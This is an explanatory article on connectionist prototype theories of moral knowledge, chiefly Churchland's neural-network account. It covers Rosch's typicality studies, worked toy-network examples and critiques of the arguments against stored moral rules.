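# Connectionist prototype theories of moral knowledge

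## What do "prototype", "similarity space" and "rule" mean here?

Connectionist prototype theories of moral knowledge are views in philosophy and cognitive science about what a morally competent person has learned. Connectionism is the attempt to explain thinking with networks of simple connected units, modelled loosely on nerve cells. The philosophers Paul Churchland and Andy Clark, who did much to apply it to ethics, hold that a competent person relies far more on learned examples than on a code of principles. She has met many cases of kindness, theft and betrayal, her brain has formed a typical pattern for each, and she understands a new situation by its likeness to one of those patterns.

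Suppose Nadia hears two jokes at work about her colleague Tom. A friend teases him about his parking, and she laughs. A manager mimics Tom's stammer in front of clients, and she winces before he has finished. Nadia is sure that the second joke was cruel and the first friendly, but she cannot say how she tells cruel jokes from friendly ones in general. The rule "Jokes about a weakness are cruel" fails, since Tom's sister teases him about the stammer every week and he enjoys it. Nadia may know a rule that she has trouble putting into words, or she may have know-how, a skill that people can have without being able to state it. Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), takes the second view and compares moral competence with basketball. An experienced player can tell a novice to pass to whichever teammate has the best chance of scoring, but the instruction doesn't help the novice recognise that teammate.

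### Prototypes and exemplars

Churchland took the word "prototype" from the psychology of concepts, as McCauley pointed out when reviewing his work in *Brainwork* (1993). That psychology began as a challenge to the old view that a category has a definition and that everything meeting the definition belongs to it fully and equally. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), Eleanor Rosch asked 209 students to rate the members of ten everyday categories, such as fruit, furniture and weapons, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one, or not a member at all). The students found the task sensible and agreed closely. When Rosch split them into random halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the students gave the top-rated item a 1.

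Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that the most typical members of a category are the ones that share most with the rest of it. They gave 400 students the names of six objects each and a minute and a half per object to list its attributes. Each category had twenty members. An attribute's weight was the number of members that had it, and a member's score was the sum of its attributes' weights. The ranking by score closely matched the ranking by typicality, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. Four of the six categories had only one attribute that belonged to all twenty members, and the other two had none. The five most typical vehicles, including the car, the truck and the bus, had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, including the elevator and skates, had 2.

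Studies of everyday categories can show only correlations, because people learned those categories long before the experiment. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings. Again, the strings that had most in common with the rest of their category were easier to learn, quicker to identify and judged more typical.

If "cruel joke" is a category of this sort, Nadia's trouble is no surprise, because there may be no feature that all cruel jokes share, though the clear cases have a great deal in common. But applying the idea to cruel jokes goes beyond the evidence, which comes from household objects, foods and letter strings. Even for those categories, Rosch's *Principles of Categorization* (1978) separated the finding that people judge some members more typical from claims about how prototypes figure in mental processing, representation and learning, for which she saw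 little evidence. The connectionists make a claim of this second kind. For them, a prototype is the central, most typical point of a learned category, and a person or a network assimilates new cases to it.

An exemplar account can also explain typicality ratings. On this account, people store no central point. They remember individual cases, called exemplars, and use them for comparison. An item is typical because it resembles many remembered cases, while an odd one resembles few. Smith and Medin (1981) describe the contrasting assumption that the concept of a bird is one summary description of the whole class, with no separate entries for the robin, the chicken or a pet canary named Fluffy. A prototype is still a summary, but it describes what is typical rather than what is required.

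The prototype and exemplar accounts can classify the same case differently. Suppose jokes are scored from 0 to 10 for how coarse their wording is, and Nadia remembers three cruel jokes that score 2, 2 and 8 and three friendly ones that score 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 4 for cruel and 6 for friendly. A new joke that scores 8 is closer to the friendly average, so it counts as friendly on the prototype account. On the simplest exemplar account it counts as cruel, because the closest remembered joke is the cruel one that scores 8.

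People may use both. In *Number of Memory Representations in Perceptual Concepts*, Salthouse had people learn dot patterns and used their reaction times to infer how many memories they kept for each concept, assuming that responses slow down as people hold more items in memory. He concluded that people rely on several specific memories at first and on a single generic one after moderate experience. This may not apply to moral concepts such as cruelty, because a person may well remember a single vivid humiliation for longer than a dot pattern.

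### Units, weights and activation space

An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections, usually simulated on a computer. Each unit has a numerical level of activity, and each connection has a numerical weight that determines how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the total through a function *f* that usually keeps the result within bounds. Its activity is *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the signals and the w's are the weights.

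Learning means changing the weights. A toy network with two input units and one output unit shows how this works, if we leave out *f* to keep the sums easy. The first input is 1 if a joke touches a sore point and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the teller is close to the target and 0 otherwise. The output should be 1 for a cruel joke and 0 for a friendly one. The weights start at 0.2 and 0.1. The manager's mimicry has inputs 1 and 0, so the output is 0.2. It should be 1, so the error is 0.8. The training procedure changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a constant called the learning rate, here 0.5. The first weight rises by 0.4 to 0.6, and the second doesn't change because its input was 0. The sister's joke has inputs 1 and 1, so the output is now 0.7. It should be 0, so both weights fall by 0.35, to 0.25 and −0.25. If training keeps alternating the two jokes,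 the weights approach 1 and −1, and the network gets both right. Nobody writes down what makes a joke cruel, though someone has to supply the right answers.

In this toy network, each weight is either positive or negative, so a feature pushes the verdict the same way whatever the other inputs are. If mimicry makes a manager's joke crueller but a sister's joke more obviously affectionate, no choice of two weights can reproduce that. Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between input and output, solves the problem because a hidden unit can come to respond to a combination such as mimicry by a sister. To train the hidden layer, the procedure works backwards from the error at the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts every weight in the direction that reduces it.

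Churchland's illustration is a network that reads emotions from faces. It has 4,096 input units, 80 middle units and 5 output units, one for each emotion. The 4,096 × 80 = 327,680 connections between the first two layers all work at the same time. He calls the network a cartoon and uses it to show a style of processing that he thinks the brain shares.

The activation space of the middle layer contains all its possible patterns of activity. It has 80 axes, one for each unit, so the activity of the 80 units at any moment is a single point in the space. If the layer had only two units and the manager's joke produced activities of 0.9 and 0.2, the joke would sit at the point (0.9, 0.2). Another cruel joke at (0.8, 0.3) would be about 0.14 away, and a friendly one at (0.1, 0.9) about 1.06 away. Before training, the points for cruel and friendly jokes are mixed together. Training separates them,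 because the output units can give different answers only to cases at different points. An activation space is a similarity space when nearness in it represents likeness between cases, and a model of such a space is also called a similarity space. In a similarity space, the prototype of a category is the centre of the region where its cases gather. Churchland proposes that lying, cheating and betraying have regions of this kind in the brain.

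In 2013 the philosopher Marcello Guarini published an analysis of a small network trained to classify cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. He stresses that the network received no information about similarity between cases. It arranged them by similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts.

Psychologists had drawn comparable maps without any network. For five of their categories, Rosch and Mervis used ratings by fifteen people per category of how alike each pair of items was, and a scaling program placed the items so that distance reflected the ratings. The more an item had in common with the rest of its category, the nearer it lay to the centre of the map, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.95. Churchland understandably found the two pictures congenial, but a map drawn from ratings only summarises what people report, and people could produce the same ratings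 with quite different mental mechanisms.

### Stored rules, describing rules and contributory principles

Prototype theorists say that moral competence does not consist in following rules, and their critics often reply that it clearly involves them. Some of this disagreement is about what "rule" means. The sentence "It is wrong to humiliate someone for a laugh" and Nadia's verdict on the manager can serve as an example.

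The sentence is a stored rule if Nadia holds it in mind and applies it. She hears the joke, retrieves the rule, checks that the joke humiliates Tom, and concludes that it was wrong. On this account, the rule causes her verdict, so her verdicts would change if she lost the rule or came to hold a different one. Churchland thinks literal rules need a language, and he argues against the idea that people "literally" consult a list of them. But someone who thinks the mind applies rules unconsciously can agree that Nadia consults no list and still think she has a stored rule, so her failure to recite it does not settle whether she has one.

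Suppose a colleague writes down Nadia's verdicts on a hundred jokes and finds that the sentence fits ninety-six of them. The sentence is then a describing rule, a general statement that fits her judgments whether or not she holds it in mind. Similarly, an equation describes the curve of a thrown ball, though the ball contains no equation. A trained network's weights are fixed, so its answers depend on its inputs in a fixed way, and some statement will always describe them exactly, even if it is only a huge table of inputs and outputs. The interesting question is therefore whether a short describing rule exists. Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a rule of restricted length and complexity a "surveyable standard".

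The same sentence can also state a contributory principle, which differs in content. Guarini's example is "Killing is wrong". Read as a total standard, it makes every killing wrong, whatever the other facts of the case. Read as a contributory standard, it makes killing count against an act, but other facts may outweigh it, such as self-defence if Jill kills Jack to protect herself. Suppose that a comedian humiliates a bully and thereby gets him to leave a child alone. On the total reading of the sentence about humiliation, the joke was wrong. On the contributory reading, the humiliation counted against the joke, but the child's safety may have counted for more. Guarini distinguishes a strong version, which specifies how much a feature counts, from the weaker one he adopts, which specifies only whether it counts for or against an act. The idea goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who in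 1930 listed "prima facie duties", such as gratitude, that always have some claim on a person though another duty may outweigh them.

Nadia might store a contributory principle, or the principle might only describe her. Guarini uses such principles in the second way, to describe a network that contains no moral sentences. The program that runs a network does contain rules, such as the formula for a unit's activity and the procedure for changing the weights. But these are rules about numbers, and they would be the same if the network were learning to recognise sonar echoes.

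### Particularism, generalism and holism

Moral particularism is the view that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a suitable supply of moral principles. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, thinks that moral questions have right answers and that people can find them without principles.

Generalism is the opposing view that moral thought and judgment depend on principles. A principle may be a standard, which explains why an act is right or wrong, or a guide, which people can follow when they decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains success but gives an investor little guidance, and "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice.

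Holism of reasons is the claim that a feature counting for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. In the encyclopedia's example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. Holism requires only that any feature *could* vary in this way, so it is compatible with some features in fact always counting the same way.

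Prototype theory is a theory of how minds store what they have learned. It is distinct from particularism, the view that moral judgment does not need principles. Dancy, a particularist, connected the two in 1999 when he suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles.

### The literature from 1989 to 2015

Churchland's *A Neurocomputational Perspective* (1989) was mainly about science. In it, he argued that understanding a theory means having the right prototypes, and he came to think the same account would fit mathematics, music and morals. He first explored moral knowledge in *The Engine of Reason, the Seat of the Soul* (1995).

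By then several philosophers had independently reached similar positions. Owen Flanagan argued in *Varieties of Moral Personality* (1991) that moral theories should respect what psychology finds out about real people. In *Moral Imagination* (1993), Mark Johnson drew on cognitive science to argue against the view that ethics consists of applying rules. Alvin Goldman argued more generally in "Ethics and Cognitive Science" (1993) that research on the mind, including research on concepts, bears on moral theory.

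*Mind and Morals* (1996), edited by Larry May, Marilyn Friedman and Clark, brought these lines of work together. Churchland wrote about how the brain represents the social world. Clark wrote about connectionism and collaborative problem solving, and his interest in collaboration led him to give moral talk a larger role than Churchland had. In 1998 Churchland extended his sketch to moral conflict, character, pathology and progress. He placed himself in the tradition of Aristotle, alongside Johnson and Flanagan, though he rejected Flanagan's doubts about moral progress. In "Word and Action" (2000), Clark tried to reconcile rules with know-how, and Churchland replied in the same volume.

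From 2006 on, Guarini trained networks on moral cases, which earlier work had mostly not done. Churchland's view was unchanged when he returned to the subject in 2015, writing that the brain's tuned connections are what is "doing the real work".

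## How could a network know right from wrong without storing rules?

In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, first published in 1998, Churchland (2009) explains how the strengths of the brain's connections could hold moral knowledge by comparing it to a simpler skill. A small network can learn to sort photographs of faces, and he suggests that the brain sorts actions and situations in the same way, with vastly more units and much longer training. He offers this as a theory of how people hold and use moral knowledge, and adds that people could not use it to work out what justice requires, just as astronomers could not use it to work out how stars evolve.

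### From faces to actions

The network in his example has three layers and learns to tell faces from other things, men from women, and a handful of named people from one another. Training sorts the patterns in its middle layer into nested regions of activation space. Faces occupy one region and everything else another, and the face region divides into a male part and a female part. Within those parts, each person the network knows has a small "hot spot", which is that person's prototype. If a new photograph of Ann produces a pattern close to Ann's hot spot, the network identifies it as Ann.

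Networks much like this existed. Garrison Cottrell, a computer scientist whose work Churchland cites, described one in the summer-school volume *Connectionist Models* (Touretzky, Elman and colleagues, 1991). He and Michael Fleming photographed 17 people between 5 and 20 times each, with various expressions, with glasses on and off, and with long hair up and down. They also took 27 random shots around the laboratory. The training set had 64 pictures of 11 of the people and 13 pictures of other things. *Categorization of faces using unsupervised feature extraction* (Fleming and Cottrell, 1990) reported that the trained network recognised new pictures of the people it had been trained on. It also classified strangers' faces as faces and, "to a great extent", as male or female.

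Cottrell's training had two stages, which Churchland's summary treats as one. In the first, a network learned to reproduce each picture at its output after compressing it through a narrow hidden layer, without being given names or labels. In the second, a separate network with a single layer of connections learned to label the pictures from the hidden layer's activity. The hidden layer's arrangement therefore came from compressing pictures, not from learning the categories.

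This partly helps Churchland, because it shows that groupings can form without labels, and children see far more of social life than anyone labels for them. But compression keeps whatever varies most from picture to picture, which may have little to do with the category someone later wants to teach. When the top of the picture was missing, Cottrell's network got 29% of the identities wrong, and he inferred that it was often relying on the forehead, where people's hair differed. A brain that compressed playground scenes might similarly retain how loud they were but not whether anyone was being unkind.

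Emotions are closer to moral matters than names are, and the method did worse on them. Churchland reported no results for his cartoon network that reads emotions from faces, but Cottrell and Janet Metcalfe had trained a real one on pictures of the same size in their study *EMPATH*. Twenty students each feigned eight emotions for a total of 160 photographs, and the network's hidden layer had 40 units. The labelling network identified the person in 99% of the pictures and made no mistakes about sex. For emotions it needed an extra layer, learned cheerful expressions much sooner than gloomy ones, and got worse at reading strangers' faces the longer it trained. The photographs were part of the problem, because the students were bad at looking miserable or bored on request. The network was also tiny by later standards, so its failures are weak evidence about what larger networks can learn. But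 they show that Churchland's cartoon makes reading emotions look easier than it was for the networks he was drawing on.

Churchland supposes that some layer of neurons in the human brain has an activation space divided into nested moral categories. The first division separates actions that matter morally from those that don't. The region of actions that matter divides into the bad and the praiseworthy, and the bad region contains smaller ones for lying, cheating, betraying, stealing, tormenting and murdering. Similar vices lie close together, as do similar virtues. A second space, made up of activation patterns across the neurons that drive the muscles, represents behaviour in a similar way, and close connections between the two spaces let a person act on what she has recognised.

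He labels his drawing of this space "conjectural" and notes that it shows only three of a very large number of axes. He cites no brain recording or simulation in which such a space appeared. The nesting is also less plausible for actions than for faces. All of Ann's photographs can sit inside the region for women, but it isn't obvious that all lies sit inside the region for bad actions, since some lies seem kind.

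### Learning and moral perception

On this account, moral learning is the slow formation of these regions. A child meets or practises many examples, and disappointed friends and cross parents correct the child's mistakes, as a program does for a simulated network. Simpler skills have to be in place before subtler ones can develop. Churchland notes that before their first birthday infants can tell happiness from sadness and not much else. Schoolchildren recognize many subtler emotions, though probably only in children like themselves, and adults can recognize emotions in almost anybody. He also expects narrow or lopsided experience to produce lopsided categories.

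On this view, moral perception is the activation of a pattern close enough to a learned prototype, in a layer at least half a dozen connections away from the sense organs. The layers are about ten milliseconds apart, so a signal can pass through several of them in well under half a second, which would explain why Nadia winced before the manager had finished his joke. The theory would also explain why moral perception has the ordinary faults of perception. People's judgment is affected by what they have just seen, what they already know and what they are attending to, and they jump to conclusions when they have seen only part of what happened.

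### A comforting falsehood

Suppose Tom stammers badly in front of clients and afterwards asks Nadia whether anyone noticed. Everyone did, but she tells him that nobody did. We can place her answer in a similarity space with two axes. One measures how much an act deceives someone and the other how much it protects them, each from 0 to 1. The axes and numbers are invented for illustration.

Nadia has two relevant prototypes. "Lie for gain" sits at (0.9, 0.1). A typical case would be a dealer who hides a car's faulty brakes, which deceives the buyer a great deal and protects him hardly at all. "Tactful kindness" sits at (0.3, 0.9), and a typical case would be a friend who changes the subject when a painful topic comes up. Her answer to Tom deceives him and also protects him, so it goes at (0.8, 0.7). Its distances from the two prototypes are:

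- from "lie for gain", √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.7)²) = √0.37 ≈ 0.61
- from "tactful kindness", √((0.3 − 0.8)² + (0.9 − 0.7)²) = √0.29 ≈ 0.54

The answer is slightly closer to tactful kindness, so Nadia sees it as a kindness. If it protected Tom a little less, scoring 0.6 on the second axis, it would be 0.51 from a lie for gain and 0.58 from tactful kindness, and she would see it as a lie for gain. The two distances are equal when the score is 0.65.

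Churchland calls a situation morally ambiguous when it tends to activate more than one prototype and the prototypes invite incompatible actions. If Nadia's answer was a kindness, she should leave it alone, and if it was a lie, she should probably admit it. He explains inner conflict as switching back and forth between two such prototypes as some feature of the situation seems more or less important. When Nadia thinks of Tom's relief, the protection seems worth 0.7. When she thinks that he will now put off getting help, it seems worth 0.6 and the answer looks like a lie. Churchland's own example is a person who wonders whether to tell a friend about someone's petty but hurtful remark.

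Two people with the same moral prototypes can disagree because they know different things about a case. Nadia and a colleague may have had the same upbringing and have the same prototypes, but if only the colleague knows that Tom has another presentation tomorrow, they may classify the answer differently. Churchland thinks they would then argue mostly by pointing out similarities to other cases. He sees the conflict as deeper when the prototypes themselves differ.

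A rule that always picks the nearest prototype also produces some silly results. An honest remark about the weather deceives nobody and protects nobody, so it sits at (0, 0). It is 0.91 from "lie for gain" and 0.95 from "tactful kindness", so the rule counts it as a lie for gain. Churchland avoids this by requiring a pattern to be sufficiently close to a prototype, and a cut-off of 0.7 would leave the remark unclassified. He also gives morally insignificant actions a region of their own. Either solution needs more than distances, because someone has to specify how close is close enough or how the insignificant region gets its borders.

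In a network that passes signals only forwards, nothing pulls Nadia's answer towards the "tactful kindness" prototype. The point stays at (0.8, 0.7) and an output unit responds to it. Suppose the unit has weights of 0.6 and −0.8 and adds a constant of 0.04. Its total is positive for every point nearer to "lie for gain" and negative for every point nearer to "tactful kindness". For Nadia's answer the total is 0.48 − 0.56 + 0.04 = −0.04, so the unit classes it as tactful kindness. The unit gives the same verdicts as a comparison with the two prototypes, but it contains neither of them. An observer can find the centre of each region and use it to describe what the network does, much as Nadia's colleague found a sentence that fitted ninety-six of her verdicts.

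Prototypes can do more in a recurrent network, in which some connections carry a layer's activity back to it a moment later. Churchland thinks such networks are closer to real brains. Their activity may settle towards a resting point, called an attractor. If each cycle moved the pattern halfway to the nearest prototype, Nadia's answer would go from (0.8, 0.7) to (0.55, 0.8), then to about (0.43, 0.85), and end very close to (0.3, 0.9). But the value for deception would then have dropped from 0.8 to about 0.3, as if she had hardly deceived Tom at all. Many people would say that she was right to reassure him and still owes him some honesty later. Ross's prima facie duties allow for this, because an outweighed duty keeps some claim on a person. A brain that kept only the prototype would lose this remaining duty to be honest, so Churchland needs the brain to keep the original pattern too.

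### The stolen banana

Churchland's most detailed example takes place in a primary school at lunchtime. You are eight years old, and you see Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael, which you recognize as a theft. That interpretation includes much that you haven't seen, such as that the banana is Michael's, that he will be upset, that Johnny has poor self-control and that there will be a noisy quarrel if nobody steps in. Churchland thinks prototypes are useful because they hold what experience has taught a person about how situations of a given kind usually develop and how to steer them.

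The interpretation also suggests what to do. You could tell Johnny off in front of everyone, take the banana and give it back, or fetch the teacher. Your choice depends on how big and mean Johnny is, how much he minds the class's disapproval, and whether the teacher is fair. You tell him off within a second of seeing his hand in the bag.

But you may have misread the scene. Perhaps Michael stole the banana from Johnny earlier, and everyone else in the class saw it but was too frightened of Michael to object. Johnny was only taking back what was his, and now both Michael and you have wronged him. Churchland thinks the brain tries theft first because it is the most probable explanation of what you saw. A person who assimilates a case to the wrong prototype also takes on all of that prototype's expectations, and these fail as events go on. Michael might look guilty, for example, and the others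 might look at you oddly. Eventually there is enough new evidence to push the brain's activity out of the first prototype's region and into that of a better one, and the whole scene suddenly looks different, a change Churchland compares to a click. He admits that some people never reach this stage, because they settle on a superficial reading and refuse to look again.

The example describes well how people make quick judgments and sometimes correct them, but it is less clear that nearness to a prototype explains the correction. Johnny's hand, the bag and the banana look the same whether he is stealing or recovering his property, and the difference lies in who owns the banana. Churchland writes as if interpreting the act as theft implied that the banana was Michael's, and quick guesses do work that way. But whether the act was a theft also depends on whether the banana was Michael's. Churchland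 can reply that learning who owns it moves the scene to a different point in the space. That is possible if the space is already sensitive to ownership, but his account does not say how a brain comes to represent something that no single scene shows.

Your classmates had the same view of Johnny's hand and the same prototypes as you, but they remembered what happened earlier. A purely feedforward network cannot represent this difference because, as Churchland acknowledges, it responds to patterns in space but not to patterns in time. He therefore uses recurrent connections to account for sequence and context. These connections make a network's response depend on its previous state as well as its present input. Suppose a unit's activity at each step is its present signal plus 0.8 times its previous activity, and its signal is 1 when Michael takes the banana and 0 otherwise. Three steps later,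 its activity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 in a child who saw him take it and 0 in you. If this unit feeds the layer that interprets the scene, the same view of Johnny's hand produces a different pattern there in that child than in you.

The trace lets earlier events affect the network's judgment, but it leaves out who did what to whom. If Johnny had stolen the banana from Michael in the morning and Michael were now taking it back, the story would involve the same two boys, the same banana and the same kinds of act. To tell the stories apart, a network has to keep track of which boy did what. A recurrent network could learn to do this, but the ability would come from how it builds its patterns, not from matching them to the nearest prototype.

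### The 1.5 billion prototypes

In 2015 Churchland used a calculation to explain how an eight-year-old could be ready for so many different situations. His cartoon network uses 327,680 connections for five emotions, or 65,536 per emotion. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so at the same rate it could hold about 1.5 billion prototypes (100 trillion ÷ 65,536). He calls this a theoretical upper limit and presumes that people have fewer.

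The figure is weak even as an upper limit, because it depends on choices made in drawing the cartoon. Each further output unit would need only 80 connections to the middle layer, so a network with a hundred categories would have about 2% more connections than the one with five. If the middle layer could distinguish a hundred kinds of pattern, the same calculation would give about 30 billion prototypes. Keeping the same number of emotions but doubling the pixels in each direction would quadruple the connections and reduce the answer to about 0.4 billion.

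Research on real brains also suggests that the number of things a network can tell apart isn't simply proportional to its size. Scientific American's *How We Save Face* reports that researchers could work out what face an animal was seeing from recordings of just 205 face cells. Each cell responds to some feature of faces, and a face corresponds to a combination of responses. The article suggests that this may be how we can identify billions of people without having billions of face cells.

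Time is also a problem. To reach 1.5 billion prototypes in an eighty-year life, a person would have to acquire a new one every 1.7 seconds, awake and asleep, and Churchland himself thinks that each one takes repeated exposure.

Even a large stock of prototypes might not explain the child's versatility. Churchland imagines that Johnny sets fire to the class library, and that Superman arrives and asks which way the culprit went. An eight-year-old would know to point at Johnny running out of the door. No child has a prototype for this scene. She has to combine what she knows about fires, culprits, rescuers and questions, and notice where Johnny is. Churchland points out that a large population of neurons can form enormously many patterns, which explains how the brain can represent such a scene. He adds, correctly, that representing a scene is not the same as understanding it. But on his account,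 understanding a scene means assimilating it to one learned prototype, and this child seems to need several at once.

### Virtue, character and unification

Churchland applies the account to the moral virtues, which he takes to be skills of perceiving, imagining, reasoning about and managing social life. A child has to learn the practices and prohibitions of the people around her, quickly recognise her own and other people's social situations, and anticipate trouble and help repair it. A person's character is her profile of these skills. No two people have the same profile, because their brains differ from the start and they learn from different experiences. Churchland welcomes this variety, regarding different characters as well-informed experiments in living from which humanity as a whole can learn.

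It follows that nobody acquires a good character overnight. Churchland is scathing about the idea of a sinner who repents in tears and is a new person by the evening. Someone may adopt a set of rules or resolve to put other people first in an afternoon, but it takes decades to become good at noticing when a colleague feels humiliated and knowing what to say. The moment of commitment is at most the start of that process. Churchland can still allow for sudden changes in how somebody sees a particular case, as in the banana example, because these need only a shift between prototypes the person already has.

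People who are skilled but bad pose a difficulty for Churchland's account of virtue. A successful swindler reads faces well, anticipates what others want and manages them expertly, and Churchland includes skill in manipulating collective behaviour in his description of the virtues. He cannot easily reply that the swindler has the wrong aims, because he rejects the view that character consists in a set of desires. He could answer that virtue also includes what a person does on recognising distress, and that this response depends on trained connections as much as the recognition does. The swindler would then lack part of the skill. This answer is consistent, but it reintroduces aims under the name of skills, and the comparison with pianists and basketball players then does little to explain what makes a skill a virtue.

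The most ambitious part of the account concerns moral theories. Scientists occasionally realise that several separate things are cases of one, as when physicists came to see planetary motion as a special case of projectile motion. Churchland thinks Hobbes did something similar when he presented people's various obligations as terms of a social contract. Paying a debt, obeying a speed limit and serving on a jury, for instance, might at first activate three unrelated prototypes. Feedback through the brain's recurrent connections then changes how the person processes all three, so that each activates the prototype of keeping one's side of a bargain, which she had previously used only for buying and selling. The three earlier prototypes become instances of this one.

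This adds a second conjecture to the first, since Churchland describes no network that has done it. It also shows a limit of explanation by similarity. Before the change, the three obligations lay far from one another and from bargains in the person's space, so nearness in that space can't be why they came together. The recurrent connections are supposed to bring them together, but Churchland does not explain what makes the bargain a better unifier than the family, for example. He does say that a set of axioms in a textbook is only a minor instance of the process, and that people can unify what they know without putting it into words.

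## Do people judge by stored rules or by likeness to familiar cases?

Much of Churchland's case for prototypes is that stored rules could not explain moral judgment. In his 2015 essay, he argues against a textbook's definition of morality as "a set of fundamental rules that guide our actions". He draws on social animals, a stroke patient in his family, a television interview, skilled performance, and the time a search through rules would take.

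In *Applied Metascience of Neuroethics*, a sympathetic commentary on the essay, Boelsen observes that all these problems for rules depend on the assumption that a literal rule needs a language. Many defenders of rules reject that assumption. They think people hold rules unconsciously, in some form other than English sentences, and their usual example is grammar. English speakers end the plural of "cat" with an *s* sound and the plural of "dog" with a *z* sound, and they do the same with words they have never heard, such as "blick" and "blig". Few of them could say that the choice depends on whether the vocal cords vibrate in the word's last sound. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition explain this by saying that speakers have a rule they don't know they have.

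The legal scholar John Mikhail and others extended the idea to morality. *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment* lists their "moral grammar" among the theories that dominated research from about 2000 to 2010. On this theory, Nadia could have a rule about humiliation stored in whatever code the brain uses.

The claim that people judge by unconscious rules is perhaps too easy to make, because some rule will describe almost any regular behaviour. Its defenders need evidence that people store such rules.

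### Animals, a stroke and a television interview

Chimpanzees, wolves, baboons and lions have no language to state rules in, yet they live in orderly groups, and their young have to learn what the others will tolerate. Churchland describes an adult chimpanzee that scolds a juvenile for stealing an infant's food and returns the food to the infant, wolves that comfort a wounded companion, and lions that share a kill among those who hunted it. If he is right about these cases, a social order with expectations and punishments doesn't need spoken rules. But a chimpanzee's brain might still store an unspoken equivalent of the rule "if a juvenile takes an infant's food, threaten it."

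The argument also depends heavily on his descriptions of the animals, but he cites no studies of them. His only two references are the textbook and a paper about the chess computer Deep Blue. A lion may let others eat because driving them off would be more trouble than the meat is worth. A chimpanzee that threatens a young thief may want the food to stay with its own relatives, or may just dislike the noise. To show that chimpanzees object to theft, experimenters would have to let an adult with nothing to gain watch one chimpanzee take another's food, then compare its reaction with how it reacts when the same food changes hands peacefully.

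The case of the stroke patient is closer to an experiment, because she lost language and Churchland could see whether she lost her moral competence too. About thirty years before he wrote, his relative, whom the family called Aunt Betty, had global aphasia, a severe loss of the ability to produce and understand language. She could still drive, shop, cook and enjoy a football match on television. She trusted people and could be trusted. When the family's children visited, she comforted the tearful ones and shared out small pastries fairly at lunch. Churchland concludes that her moral understanding worked much as before, although she could no longer form or understand a rule.

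If that is right, an adult can exercise moral competence without rules in English. But the woman had learned this competence over decades of talking and listening, so her case doesn't show that anyone could acquire it without language. What she had lost is also less clear than Churchland suggests. He says that a stroke of this kind destroys even the capacity for thoughts with a linguistic structure, but her family could observe only that she didn't speak or follow speech. And an unconscious rule stored outside the brain's language areas would have survived the stroke.

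The pastries are a weak test because "the same number each" is about as simple as a moral rule can be. A controlled study would need several patients, healthy people of the same age for comparison, and harder cases presented without words. For example, the patients might watch a silent film in which one child eats a pastry that the host had set aside for another, and then point to the child they think deserves the last one.

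Churchland cites the example of Lynn Westmoreland, a congressman from Georgia who appeared on the satirical television show *The Colbert Report* to defend displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse. He said they were the foundation of morality. When the host asked him to list them, he gave "Don't lie", "don't steal" and "don't kill", then admitted he couldn't name them all. Churchland presumes that Westmoreland is a decent man and infers that his decency doesn't come from a memorized list.

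If Westmoreland is decent, the interview shows that a person can be decent without being able to recite the code he professes. But people can know things they fail to list when asked. Most people would miss several names if asked to list everyone at their office, yet would recognise all of them in the corridor. The three commandments Westmoreland remembered matter in ordinary life, while the ones he forgot include the bans on graven images and on working on the Sabbath. A man who lived by a short list of stored rules might well have given the same answer.

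### Skill and speed

Pianists, basketball players and chess grandmasters practise for years, and none of them can make a novice an expert by telling him what they know. Churchland thinks that even a novice who memorised 10,000 rules of basketball couldn't find the relevant one in time to use it. But the inability to teach a skill by telling doesn't show that experts have no rules, because English speakers follow rules when they form plurals and can't pass on that skill by telling either.

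Moral dumbfounding occurs when someone insists that an act is wrong but can't give a reason, typically about a harmless taboo act such as consensual incest. In *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) attribute this to how people practice moral judgment. They think it is a learned skill of sorting things into right and wrong. People usually condemn incest and then change the subject, so they get plenty of practice at judging it wrong and almost none at giving reasons. Similarly, people struggle to explain why they would count an imaginary creature as a cat. This is a good explanation, but unconscious rules could also explain dumbfounding, since people can't report a rule they have no access to.

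Churchland uses chess to argue that a brain that worked by rules would be hopelessly slow. A player has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent has about 30 replies to each. To look two full cycles ahead, a computer has to evaluate 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences of moves. For four cycles the number is 30⁸, or about 656 billion, which Churchland rounds up to a trillion. At 100 million evaluations a second, a trillion would take 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for a single move. Programmers reduced the time by having the computer ignore unpromising moves, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Churchland thinks this was possible only because computers are about a trillion times faster than we are. Their clocks run a million times faster than any cycle in the brain, and their signals travel a million times faster than signals in a nerve.

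Multiplying the two millions counts much of the same advantage twice, because faster signals are part of what lets a computer run more cycles per second. A courier who rides ten times faster, and so makes ten times as many deliveries a day, is not a hundred times more productive.

The larger problem is that Deep Blue spent its time imagining future positions rather than searching for the relevant rule, and Nadia doesn't need to look ahead to see that the manager's joke is cruel. The library of 10,000 rules is a better comparison. Nadia winced almost at once, but a brain could check that many rules in that time if it checked them together. Churchland says that the brain manages at most about a hundred cycles a second, so checking them one per cycle would take 100 seconds. But on his own account the brain's connections work simultaneously, so if 10,000 groups of neurons each responded to the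 conditions of one rule, they could all check the scene in the same hundredth of a second.

So the argument works against a mind that reads through its rules one by one. A mind that checks them in parallel has a different problem, because several rules may match the same case and something has to settle which prevails. The prototype account has the same problem with cases that lie between two prototypes, like Nadia's reassurance to Tom.

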